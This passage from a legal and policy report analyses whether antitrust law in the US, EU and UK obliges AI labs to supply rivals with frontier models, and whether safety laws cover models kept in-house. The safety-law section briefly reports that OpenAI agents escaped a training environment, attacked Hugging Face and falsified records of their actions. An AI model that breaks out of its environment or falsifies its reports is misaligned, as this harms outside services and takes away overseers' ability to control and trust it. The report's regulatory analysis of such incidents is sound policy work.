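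Birch would have two advantages over the app developers in the Facebook case. First, Alder charges for every request, so it would lose money by refusing Birch. Access to Facebook's tools was free, so the company gave up no short-term profit by refusing it, as *Amicus Brief in the Matter of State of New York et al* (2022) argued in Facebook's defence. (The brief is by ITIF, a think tank that often opposes new technology regulation.) Second, the court's objection about past dealing applied only to apps that Facebook had never worked with. For the seven apps that the states said Facebook had disconnected, the judges relied mainly on the facts that Facebook had abandoned the policy in 2018 and that seven was a tiny number beside the 10 million apps and websites connected to its network. The opinion therefore doesn't settle what would happen if Alder used a similar clause today to disconnect a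 major paying customer.

### Applying the tests to withheld models

The table assumes that Alder has monopoly power, which Birch would have to prove first in a monopolisation case. It distinguishes between a model that Alder withdrew from Birch and one that Birch never had, because the companies' past relationship matters so much in US law.

| Situation | Aspen Skiing and Trinko | Novell | Essential facilities | Conditional dealing |
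|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet released | Weak, because Alder has sold this model to nobody and has reason to test it | Fails if the delay benefits Alder overall | Weak, because other models are on sale and this one is coming | Applies only if early access depends on avoiding Cedar |
| Released only to chosen partners | Weak unless Alder used to supply Birch with similar models | Fails if Alder has a real security reason or profits overall | Possible if no other model will do, but security is a good defence | Applies if partners must promise not to buy from Cedar |
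| Sold to everyone except rivals, after supplying Birch | Strong, if Birch offers the normal price and Alder has no good reason to refuse | Fails if Alder Code gains more than Alder loses in model sales | Depends on whether Cedar's model is a real alternative | Applies if Birch can return only by dropping Cedar |
| Sold to everyone except rivals, and never to Birch | Weak, although the product already exists | Fails without a past relationship | Depends on whether Cedar's model is a real alternative | Applies if Alder offers supply only to toolmakers that avoid Cedar |
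| Never offered to anyone | Very weak, because there is no relationship, price or product | Fails without a past relationship | Very weak, because Alder would have to create the service | Does not apply, because there is no sale to attach a condition to |

Birch's case is strongest when Alder withdraws a model that Birch already uses. The past sales show that supply was practical and presumably profitable, and a judge can use the old contract to set the terms. Some of these features were present when Anthropic cut off Windsurf, but Anthropic could cite the start-up's planned sale to OpenAI and a shortage of computing power as its reasons.

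Birch's claim is hardest to win if Alder never sells the model. Birch would be asking the court to make Alder offer a new product, and Alder could answer that it treats Birch the same as everyone else.

If Alder keeps selling Birch the old model and reserves the new one for Alder Code, the result is less certain but probably still favours Alder. Birch could argue that it had always received each new model at launch, so the relationship covered new versions too. Alder would reply that the latest model is a new product that it had never supplied. In the worked example, this strategy left Alder $5 million better off, which would probably protect it under Novell even if the court accepted Birch's argument.

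Safety could give Alder a valid reason in any of these situations, but not every safety argument would work. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. The case involved an agreement rather than one company's refusal, but it suggests that Alder should argue that Birch can't protect this model from misuse, not that the world would be safer with fewer AI companies.

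### The FTC Act and the bill that failed

Section 5 of the FTC's founding statute prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which include everything the Sherman Act prohibits and some conduct beyond it. In 2022 the FTC interpreted this power broadly in a policy statement, but it doesn't bind the courts. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so Birch would have to persuade it to act, and an FTC order would not bring Birch tripled damages.

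Courts have stopped the FTC from using Section 5 to create a general duty to treat customers equally. In the 1970s the publisher of the main US directory of airline flights gave small commuter airlines worse listings than large ones. The FTC ordered it to stop discriminating without a good reason. An appeals court overturned the order in 1980 because it would have let the agency second-guess any monopolist whose decisions affected competition in another industry. The FTC would have a better case against Alder, which makes a coding tool and benefits directly when Birch does worse, whereas the publisher didn't run an airline. Even so, the FTC's power to act would be uncertain, and Alder would be a well-funded opponent.

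In 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 16 to 6 for an earlier version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have changed the law for large platforms. The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it expired at the end of that Congress. The 2026 version would not cover Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Access as a remedy in the Google search case

A court has much more freedom to order access after a company has broken the law in some other way. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly, mainly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make Google the default search engine. The violation was exclusive dealing rather than a refusal to share, but the deals had kept competitors short of the users and data they needed to improve.

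In September 2025 Mehta therefore ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its data on how people use search results. Google must also sell them search results for a limited period while they build their own systems. He did not make Google share its advertising data or sell the Chrome browser. AI companies that offer search can qualify, so a lab could benefit from the order.

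This is the nearest modern precedent for making a lab share a model, and the most similar part is the sale of search results. A competitor sends Google a query and pays for the answer, much as Birch sends Alder a prompt, but it doesn't receive Google's ranking software, just as an API customer doesn't receive a model's weights. If a court found that Alder had used exclusive contracts to keep toolmakers away from Cedar, it could in principle order Alder to supply those toolmakers or to help Cedar recover the business it had lost.

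Mehta's order also shows how much work such a remedy involves. The court has to decide who qualifies, what they receive and how to protect users' privacy, and a technical committee helps supervise the result. A frontier model goes out of date faster than search data, so an order that covered only Alder's current model might be worthless within a year. An order that covered all future models would require the court to supervise Alder's releases.

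Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing until the appeal was over. The government also appealed because it had wanted stronger remedies. Google's appeal could make it harder to obtain a future order against a lab, particularly if the appeals court decides that Mehta went further than the violation justified.

No US court appears to have ruled on whether a lab must supply a competitor with a frontier model. In the best-known AI competition lawsuit, xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that their deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out other chatbots. xAI wants access to iPhone users, not to OpenAI's model.

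A toolmaker that sued for access could wait years for a result. Novell sued in 2004 over events in 1994, and lost its appeal in 2013. MCI sued in 1974, and nine years later the courts still hadn't settled how much AT&T owed it. Birch could ask for a temporary order to keep its supply going during the case, but it would first have to persuade a judge that it was likely to win.

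## Does European competition law oblige a lab to share?

Birch would have a better chance in Europe than in the US if Alder already sells its model to outside developers. If Alder uses the model only in-house, European law probably wouldn't help Birch much either. No European court has ruled on whether a lab must supply a competitor with a frontier model, so the answer has to be inferred from judgments about other products and services, including newspaper deliveries, television listings, shopping websites and car dashboards.

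The main provision is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. Birch could complain to the European Commission or to a national competition authority. The Commission can order Alder to stop and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Birch could also sue in a national court, but it would recover only its actual losses, not triple damages as in the US.

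### When a lab is dominant

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, defines dominance as economic strength that lets a company act largely independently of its competitors and customers. Since the *AKZO* judgment of 1991, it has presumed dominance at a market share of 50%, though the company can try to rebut this. Under the Commission's guidance, dominance is unlikely below 40%, but the EU courts accepted that British Airways was dominant with a share just under that.

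The two surveys of business spending each show a different lab with a share just over 50%. A US court would probably see such a share as borderline, whereas in the EU the lab would have to explain why it wasn't dominant. But neither survey measures what European toolmakers buy. A lab would surely also cite a 2013 merger case about Skype, in which the EU's General Court accepted that large shares can be short-lived in a young industry with rapid innovation.

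Several companies can also be dominant together under Article 102. That gives Birch an argument it lacks under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, but Birch would have to show that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google behaved as a single entity in the market, for example by watching and matching one another's terms. Separate refusals by all three wouldn't be enough.

### The Bronner conditions

The strictest test comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Oscar Bronner* (1998). Mediaprint published two Austrian newspapers with a combined 46.8% of daily circulation and ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery service. Bronner's newspaper, Der Standard, had 3.6%. Bronner offered to pay Mediaprint to deliver it, and Mediaprint refused.

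The Court held that such a refusal is an abuse only if it meets three conditions:

- The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that asked for access.
- The dominant company has no objective justification for refusing.
- The service is indispensable to the other company's business, because no actual or potential substitute exists.

Bronner failed on the last condition. It could sell its newspaper, Der Standard, by post, in shops and at kiosks, even if these were less convenient for readers. It also didn't matter that Der Standard was too small to pay for its own delivery network. Bronner would have had to show that a second network wasn't viable even for newspapers with about as many readers as Mediaprint's.

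This would be a serious problem for Birch, as it is under the US essential facilities doctrine. A court would ask whether a company with roughly Alder's volume of business could train a comparable model, and Cedar has already trained one. An open model might also count as a substitute, much as postal delivery did in Der Standard's case.

The Bronner conditions do not require a history of dealing between the companies, which is important in US law, but past dealing can help show what the customer needs. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a chemical company stopped supplying an Italian manufacturer with the raw material for a tuberculosis drug because it had decided to make the drug itself. The Court found this to be an abuse. A drug developer that depended on Alder's model and had no good alternative would be in a similar position if Alder cut it off to develop medicines of its own.

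### Intellectual property in Magill, IMS Health and Microsoft

Alder might argue that its model is intellectual property and that Birch must therefore also show that the refusal to share prevents a new product that consumers want. This condition comes from *Magill* (1995). Broadcasters in Ireland and the UK each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop an Irish publisher, Magill, from producing one that covered every channel. The Court ruled against the broadcasters because they had prevented a new product that viewers wanted, Magill couldn't make its guide without their listings, they had no justification for refusing, and the refusal shut out all competition in weekly guides.

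In *IMS Health* (2004), the Court explained what counts as new. IMS sold data on drug sales in Germany, which it divided into 1,860 small areas. Drug companies had grown used to this map, and a competitor wanted to use it too. The Court said that a competitor can demand a licence only if it intends to offer something that the owner doesn't and for which there is potential demand. A Birch tool that did the same work as Alder Code would fail this test, but one that translated old banking software might pass if Alder Code couldn't do that.

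The EU's lower court was more generous to companies seeking access in *Microsoft* (2007). Microsoft had refused to give competing makers of office server software the technical information their products needed to work smoothly with Windows, which ran on more than 90% of personal computers. The Commission fined it €497 million, and the court upheld the decision. The Commission didn't have to identify a specific new product that the refusal had blocked. It could show instead that the refusal harmed consumers by holding back technical development. The court also accepted that a risk to effective competition was enough, so the Commission didn't have to wait until every competitor had left the market. Birch could use this reasoning to argue that coding tools would improve more slowly if only Alder Code had the best model.

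Birch probably does not need an intellectual property licence, because it wants Alder to run the model and send back answers while the weights stay on Alder's computers. That looks more like asking Mediaprint to deliver a newspaper than asking a broadcaster for permission to copy its listings. A court that agreed would apply the Bronner conditions without the extra condition for intellectual property licences. Alder's argument would be much stronger if Birch asked for the weights.

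### Google Shopping and unequal terms

The Bronner conditions don't apply if a dominant company already supplies its competitors but treats them unfairly. In 2017 the Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The European Court of Justice upheld the fine in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-48/22 P* (2024), usually called Google Shopping.

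Google had put its own shopping results in prominent boxes with pictures. Competing services appeared only as ordinary links, which Google's algorithms tended to push down the page. Google argued that its competitors were in effect demanding access to a separate facility, the boxes, so the Commission should have had to show that the Bronner conditions were met. The European Court of Justice (2024) disagreed because the boxes were part of a results page on which competitors could already appear, and the complaint was about the terms of that access.

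The Court also said that a dominant company doesn't automatically break the law by favouring its own products. Google's conduct was an abuse because shopping services got a large share of their visitors from Google and couldn't effectively replace that traffic, users mostly looked at the first three to five results, and newcomers would have found it very hard to enter the search market.

Suppose Alder answers requests from Alder Code in 2 seconds and requests from Birch in 2.4 seconds. Birch wouldn't have to prove that it can't survive without Alder's model, but it would have to show that the delay could really weaken competition. If Birch's customers barely noticed the delay, or if Birch could get equally quick answers from Cedar, the claim would probably fail. Birch's case would be stronger if Alder had also deliberately reduced the quality of Birch's answers, because that would be closer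 to what Google did when it both promoted its own service and demoted the others.

EU law also differs from US law on the earlier example, in which Birch makes a loss because Alder charges every toolmaker $90 per customer for the model. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the Court held that a dominant supplier can break the law by leaving equally efficient competitors too little margin, even if it has no duty to supply them. Alder Code also makes a loss on paper at that price, which is good evidence that an equally efficient toolmaker couldn't survive. The US Supreme Court rejected this kind of claim two years earlier in *linkLine*.

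### Android Auto and platforms built for others

In the Android Auto case, Google could not rely on the Bronner conditions as a defence, even though it had refused a competitor access altogether rather than giving it worse terms. Android Auto puts smartphone apps on a car's built-in screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an Italian app for finding and booking charging points, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

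The authority had tried to satisfy the Bronner test. It reasoned that access was indispensable because drivers had no convenient and safe alternative while driving, according to *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, a presentation by a Commission lawyer giving his personal views (Castillo de la Torre, 2025). This reasoning was strained, since people could still use JuicePass on their phones.

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) dropped the indispensability condition for platforms that a company has not built solely for its own business. Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps too. Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse if access would make another company's app more attractive to consumers, even if the app can survive without it. The refusal must still be capable of harming competition. The Court saw less reason to worry about property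 rights and investment, because a company that builds a platform for others expects to share it.

Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025), a law firm's analysis, makes two points that would help Birch. An app maker can win even if its business has kept growing, so a claim wouldn't fail just because independent toolmakers' sales have nearly tripled. An app maker can also win before the dominant company sells a competing product. Google Maps had no comparable charging function at the time, but Google could have added one. A start-up that makes contract-review software might therefore have a claim against Alder before Alder launches a legal tool.

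Google had no template, or standard design, for electric-car charging apps. The Court said that it must develop one within a reasonable time unless doing so would compromise the platform's security or integrity or was technically impossible. Google could ask for an appropriate fee. Clifford Chance stresses that the Court did not go as far as requiring dominant companies to develop whole new products. An order to write a template also demands much less than an order to turn a research model into a commercial service.

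### Which judgment fits a frontier model

The kind of withholding would largely decide how difficult Birch's case is, assuming that Alder is dominant.

| What Alder does | Closest judgment | Birch's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a model only for its own research | Bronner | Proving that nobody could build a substitute |
| Supplies a model only to twelve banks | Probably Bronner | Showing that Alder built the model for outsiders in general |
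| Sells a model to everyone except toolmakers | Android Auto | Proving harm to competition when Cedar's model is available |
| Sells Birch the same model on worse terms | Google Shopping | Proving that the difference matters |
| Sells Birch an old model and runs Alder Code on a new one | Unclear | Showing that both models belong to one service |

Having twelve banks as partners probably doesn't make Alder's private model an open platform. The Court applied the strict conditions to Mediaprint even though it delivered one newspaper that it didn't publish. However, that newspaper's publisher also paid Mediaprint for printing and other distribution. If Alder kept adding partners, the model would at some point start to look like something it had built for others.

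When Alder keeps its newest model for Alder Code, Birch can argue that Alder's API is an open platform and the choice of model is one of its terms, just as the boxes were part of Google's results page. Alder can answer that it prices and sells each model separately, so the new one is a separate product that it has never offered to anyone. Birch's argument seems better if Alder has always put its new models on the API after a few months, and Alder's seems better if it designed this model for internal work from the beginning.

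The lab's intention during development could therefore matter a great deal. A court would probably apply Bronner to the exploratory models that Anthropic never intends to release. But Anthropic and OpenAI may have originally meant to sell the models that Mills described in November 2026. If so, a competitor could argue that Android Auto applies, and the lab would have to rely on safety as its justification. To avoid this argument, a lab could record at the start of training that a model was for internal use.

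### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives the largest platforms fixed duties, so nobody has to prove dominance or an abuse. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that provide an important service between businesses and consumers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets these thresholds:

- It had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the past year.
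- It offers the same core platform service in at least three EU countries.
- The service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the past three years.

The Commission can also designate a smaller company after an investigation, but the service must always fit one of the Act's ten categories: online intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising.

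None of these categories is generative AI. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) listed seven gatekeepers in April: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI were not among them, although each is worth far more than €75 billion. ICLE points out that the Act can therefore cover AI features that an existing gatekeeper adds to its services but miss a new AI company, however powerful it becomes.

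Many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted the Act to cover AI better. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* summarises the outcome as a decision not to add generative AI services for now. The review itself is a little more open, because the Commission found no current need to amend the Act but said it would assess whether some AI services already qualify as virtual assistants. The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, also names gatekeepers' favouritism towards their own AI services as a concern.

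Designation as a virtual assistant could bring a popular chatbot under the Act, but it would do little for a toolmaker that buys access to a model through an API. The cloud computing category might fit an API better, since the customer rents the use of someone else's computers. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Designating them would not settle whether access to a lab's model is also a cloud service.

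The Act's ban on self-preferencing is also narrow. It only stops a gatekeeper from favouring its own products in ranking and in the related indexing and crawling. A search engine could not put its own coding tool at the top of the results because it owns the tool, but Alder could still reserve a model for Alder Code. A different provision bars gatekeepers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them, which would help Birch if the Act covered APIs.

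In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, not the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function now needs risk assessments and independent audits. These duties don't include supplying competitors. The decision could still matter later, because search engines are one of the ten categories of service the DMA covers, and ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users are more than three times the DMA's user threshold.

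### The UK regime

The UK's digital markets regime has no fixed list of services, so it could fit Birch's complaint better. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses rely on it. It must also have annual turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

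The CMA can then write rules for that company. It could, for instance, require Alder to offer toolmakers fair terms, or stop it from using its position in models to favour Alder Code. Such rules would be close to the neutrality rule the Vanderbilt group wants, but would apply only to a lab the CMA had investigated.

The biggest labs would probably meet the size threshold. Anthropic's recent revenue is well above the rate needed to pass £25 billion in a year. The CMA would find it much harder to show that Anthropic's market power is entrenched, because it must look at least five years ahead. Market shares have changed so quickly that a forecast of Anthropic's position in 2031 would be little more than a guess.

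The CMA's first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's general search and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. The CMA included Google's AI-written search summaries but left out the Gemini assistant, which it said it would keep under review.

### Meta, WhatsApp and competing chatbots

The closest current case on access to AI markets concerns WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms that barred companies from offering general AI assistants through WhatsApp's tools for businesses. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available in the app.

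The Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend these terms in December 2025, and its investigation was due to finish around the end of 2026. The Commission also opened its own case in December 2025. Meta then offered to let competitors back in for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

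On 9 June 2026 the Commission issued an interim order requiring Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. According to the Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026), this was the first such order since 2019. The Commission can issue one if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm to competition. Chan reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029.

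Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. The Commission has since published its full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that competitors didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressure on the system justified excluding them. The order is temporary, and the Commission has not made a final finding that Meta broke the law.

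The speed of the case is encouraging for Birch. The Commission took about six months from opening its investigation to ordering access, far less time than Novell's lawsuit took in the US. The fee dispute is also encouraging, because it shows that the Commission won't necessarily accept an offer of access at a price competitors can't afford.

But chatbot companies use WhatsApp to reach customers, and a chatbot such as OpenAI's, which runs on OpenAI's own model, can work without it. Birch's coding tool can't work without a model from some supplier. Although this makes a model seem more essential than WhatsApp, it may be easier to replace. Birch can send its requests to Cedar, while a chatbot company can't persuade all of WhatsApp's users to move to another messaging service.

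Meta had also let competing assistants use WhatsApp before it changed its terms, so the Commission could order it to restore the old terms. If Alder cut Birch off from a model Alder already sells, the Commission could do much the same. But if Alder had only used the model in-house, there would be no earlier access to restore.

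## Do AI safety laws cover models that are never released?

Competition law gives Birch little claim to a model that Alder uses only in-house, but safety law may still require Alder to tell a regulator about it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois explicitly cover internal use. They mostly require reports, and none lets an official forbid a lab from using a model. The EU's AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name, and it is still unclear how far the Act applies to it. US federal arrangements depend on a model's release, so they mostly don't cover one that Alder never releases.

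### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is, roughly, a model together with the interface, tools and permissions that let it do a job. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market or put systems into service.

"Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that a lab does this when it gives an internal system to staff in its EU offices, even if the lab is American and sells nothing. But it is unclear how authorities will interpret "in the Union". If only Alder's staff in San Francisco use the system, Alder may be outside this part of the Act.

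Covering the system achieves little by itself, because the heaviest duties on systems apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The duties meant for frontier labs concern general-purpose models, which Article 2 covers only when a company places them on the market. The Act defines this as first supplying a model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity" (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

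That wording seems to require a customer. Pistillo replies that an EU regulation on deforestation uses the same phrase to include goods that a trader uses in its own business. A definition from a law on another subject is not a strong argument, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act supports the same reading. It counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

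The guidance follows recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. If a lab builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Apollo Research thinks this covers most internal frontier models, because a model can't do much work until the lab connects it to tools and gives it permissions.

The recital then makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, seems to remove this exception for the most capable models, because it says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which frontier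 models easily exceed. But a recital only helps to interpret the Act and can't create a duty on its own. A lab could also argue that "always" applies only once the model is on the market.

If Alder Code runs on an internal-only model, the model is essential to a product, so Alder has a weak case for staying outside the Act. The exception would apply if Alder used the model only to sort its invoices and the model had no systemic risk. Using the model to design the next public model falls between these cases, because customers never use the internal model but might not have the public one without it.

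Alder could also try to claim the research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this protects models built for scientific study, such as those that safety researchers deliberately train to misbehave, not those that speed up a company's commercial development. Alder would have difficulty showing that a general-purpose model that also writes code for its products meets the "sole purpose" requirement. A drug-discovery system like IsoDDE fits the wording a little better, but it probably isn't a general-purpose model in the first place.

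Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work done before internal deployment, but not the deployment itself. OpenAI's prototype was still being tested when it broke into Hugging Face, so the exclusion might have covered it. The exclusion doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, but OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation.

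### The Code of Practice and EU enforcement

Labs can show they comply with the Act's duties on models by signing a Code of Practice, which the Commission approved in 2025. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research, the use that most worries advocates of oversight, as a possible source of systemic risk. But labs define their own risk levels, so Alder could decide its offices are a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there.

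The Code's most informative document is the Model Report, which contains test results and describes what a model can do. A lab must provide the report when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for an internal-only model, regulators would mainly see the lab's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. This doesn't fit well with their own reading of recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, Alder should have to provide a Model Report for it too.

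Regulators might also learn about the internal model indirectly. Pistillo quotes a part of the Code that requires a Model Report to outline how the lab plans to improve the model over the following six months, and any other AI models it will use to do so. So Alder's report on a model it sells could mention an unreleased model used to improve it.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on models since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers go well beyond those in the American state laws, but to use them on an unreleased model, the Commission first has to know that the model exists and then show that the Act covers it.

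### California

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, so Alder has duties before it has a product to sell. Most of the duties on internal use apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

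The revenue test could exempt a company from some requirements because it keeps its models internal. A start-up that raised billions from investors but never sold access to a model would have little or no revenue. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of internal use.

SB 53 requires a lab to publish a report on a model before deploying it, and defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. Alder therefore never has to publish a report on a model it keeps in-house.

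Other duties cover that model. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how it reviews safety assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The lab decides what its framework says, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow it. So if Alder's framework promises an outside test before most staff can use a new model, the state can enforce that promise. But Alder can drop the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

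A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. Birch's loss of customers would not meet this definition, however large the loss.

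Alder must give California's emergency services office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This clause doesn't itself require Alder to assess anything. If Alder made no assessment in the spring, it could say that it had nothing to summarise, unless its framework had promised one.

Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and nobody can obtain them through a public records request. The law lets the state pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't cover the summaries.

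A lab has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly. If a spy steals the weights of Alder's unreleased model, or Alder loses control of the model, the event counts only once it has caused death or injury. According to public accounts, the model that escaped from OpenAI's training environment in September hurt nobody, so its escape would not count as a loss of control under this law.

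A lab must also report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of what they had done, and OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not their honesty. California could argue that this met these conditions, but OpenAI could answer that small falsifications by agents trying to pass a test did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

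The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It would cover one of Alder's safety testers, but a chemist who noticed the model doing something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. At that rate, an EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. Bad publicity would probably worry a large lab more than the Californian penalty.

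### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments then brought it into line with California's law. Hochul signed them in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in the summer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat most of California's definitions and its duties on internal use, often word for word, and differ mainly in enforcement.

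| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Reporting on a schedule other than quarterly | Lab chooses | State must agree | Lab chooses, though the state may have a say |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large labs must register | No | Every two years | Every year |
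| Own whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If Alder trained a model in Texas and only its staff in California used it, Alder would not have to tell New York about it. The law would probably cover the model if a few researchers used it from a Manhattan office.

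To register in New York, a lab must give its name, offices, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to list its models. The state will publish the names of registered labs and can fine a lab $1,000 for each day it fails to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. New York can also share the summaries of internal risks with other government bodies and must consider sending them to its attorney general, so more officials could see them than in California.

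Illinois goes furthest, requiring independent audits. California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They do require a large lab to describe how it uses outsiders to assess risks, but the lab itself decides what to commit to, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

From 2028, a large lab must hire an auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, but the lab may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The lab then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

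Because the audit covers the duty to send summaries of internal risks, an auditor could compare a summary with the tests behind it. That is an improvement on METR's position after the Hugging Face break-in, when METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it. But the lab still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor also checks whether Alder has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe, so Alder could pass with a weak framework that it followed carefully.

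The Illinois clause on internal-use summaries has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply from January 2027, a year before Illinois law requires labs to have a framework. Most large labs will already have a framework because of California law.

### The federal government

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

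A model that Alder never plans to release has no release date, so the 30 days never begin. Alder could still volunteer access, and officials could ask for it. The framework might include more about internal models, but in early November the administration was refusing to release details of it, according to The Information's article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

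The government has gone further than the order suggests. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

By July the government was also deciding which organisations could use some restricted models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The article cites a CNBC report that Anthropic needed approval for its list of Glasswing partners, and that OpenAI needed it for the partners in Daybreak, a similar programme. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed.

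All these measures control who outside the lab can use a model. An order to withdraw a model from customers doesn't in itself stop the lab's own staff from using it, so the model can become almost internal-only for a few weeks. If labs face delay and negotiation with officials only when they release a model, they have one more reason to keep their best models in-house.

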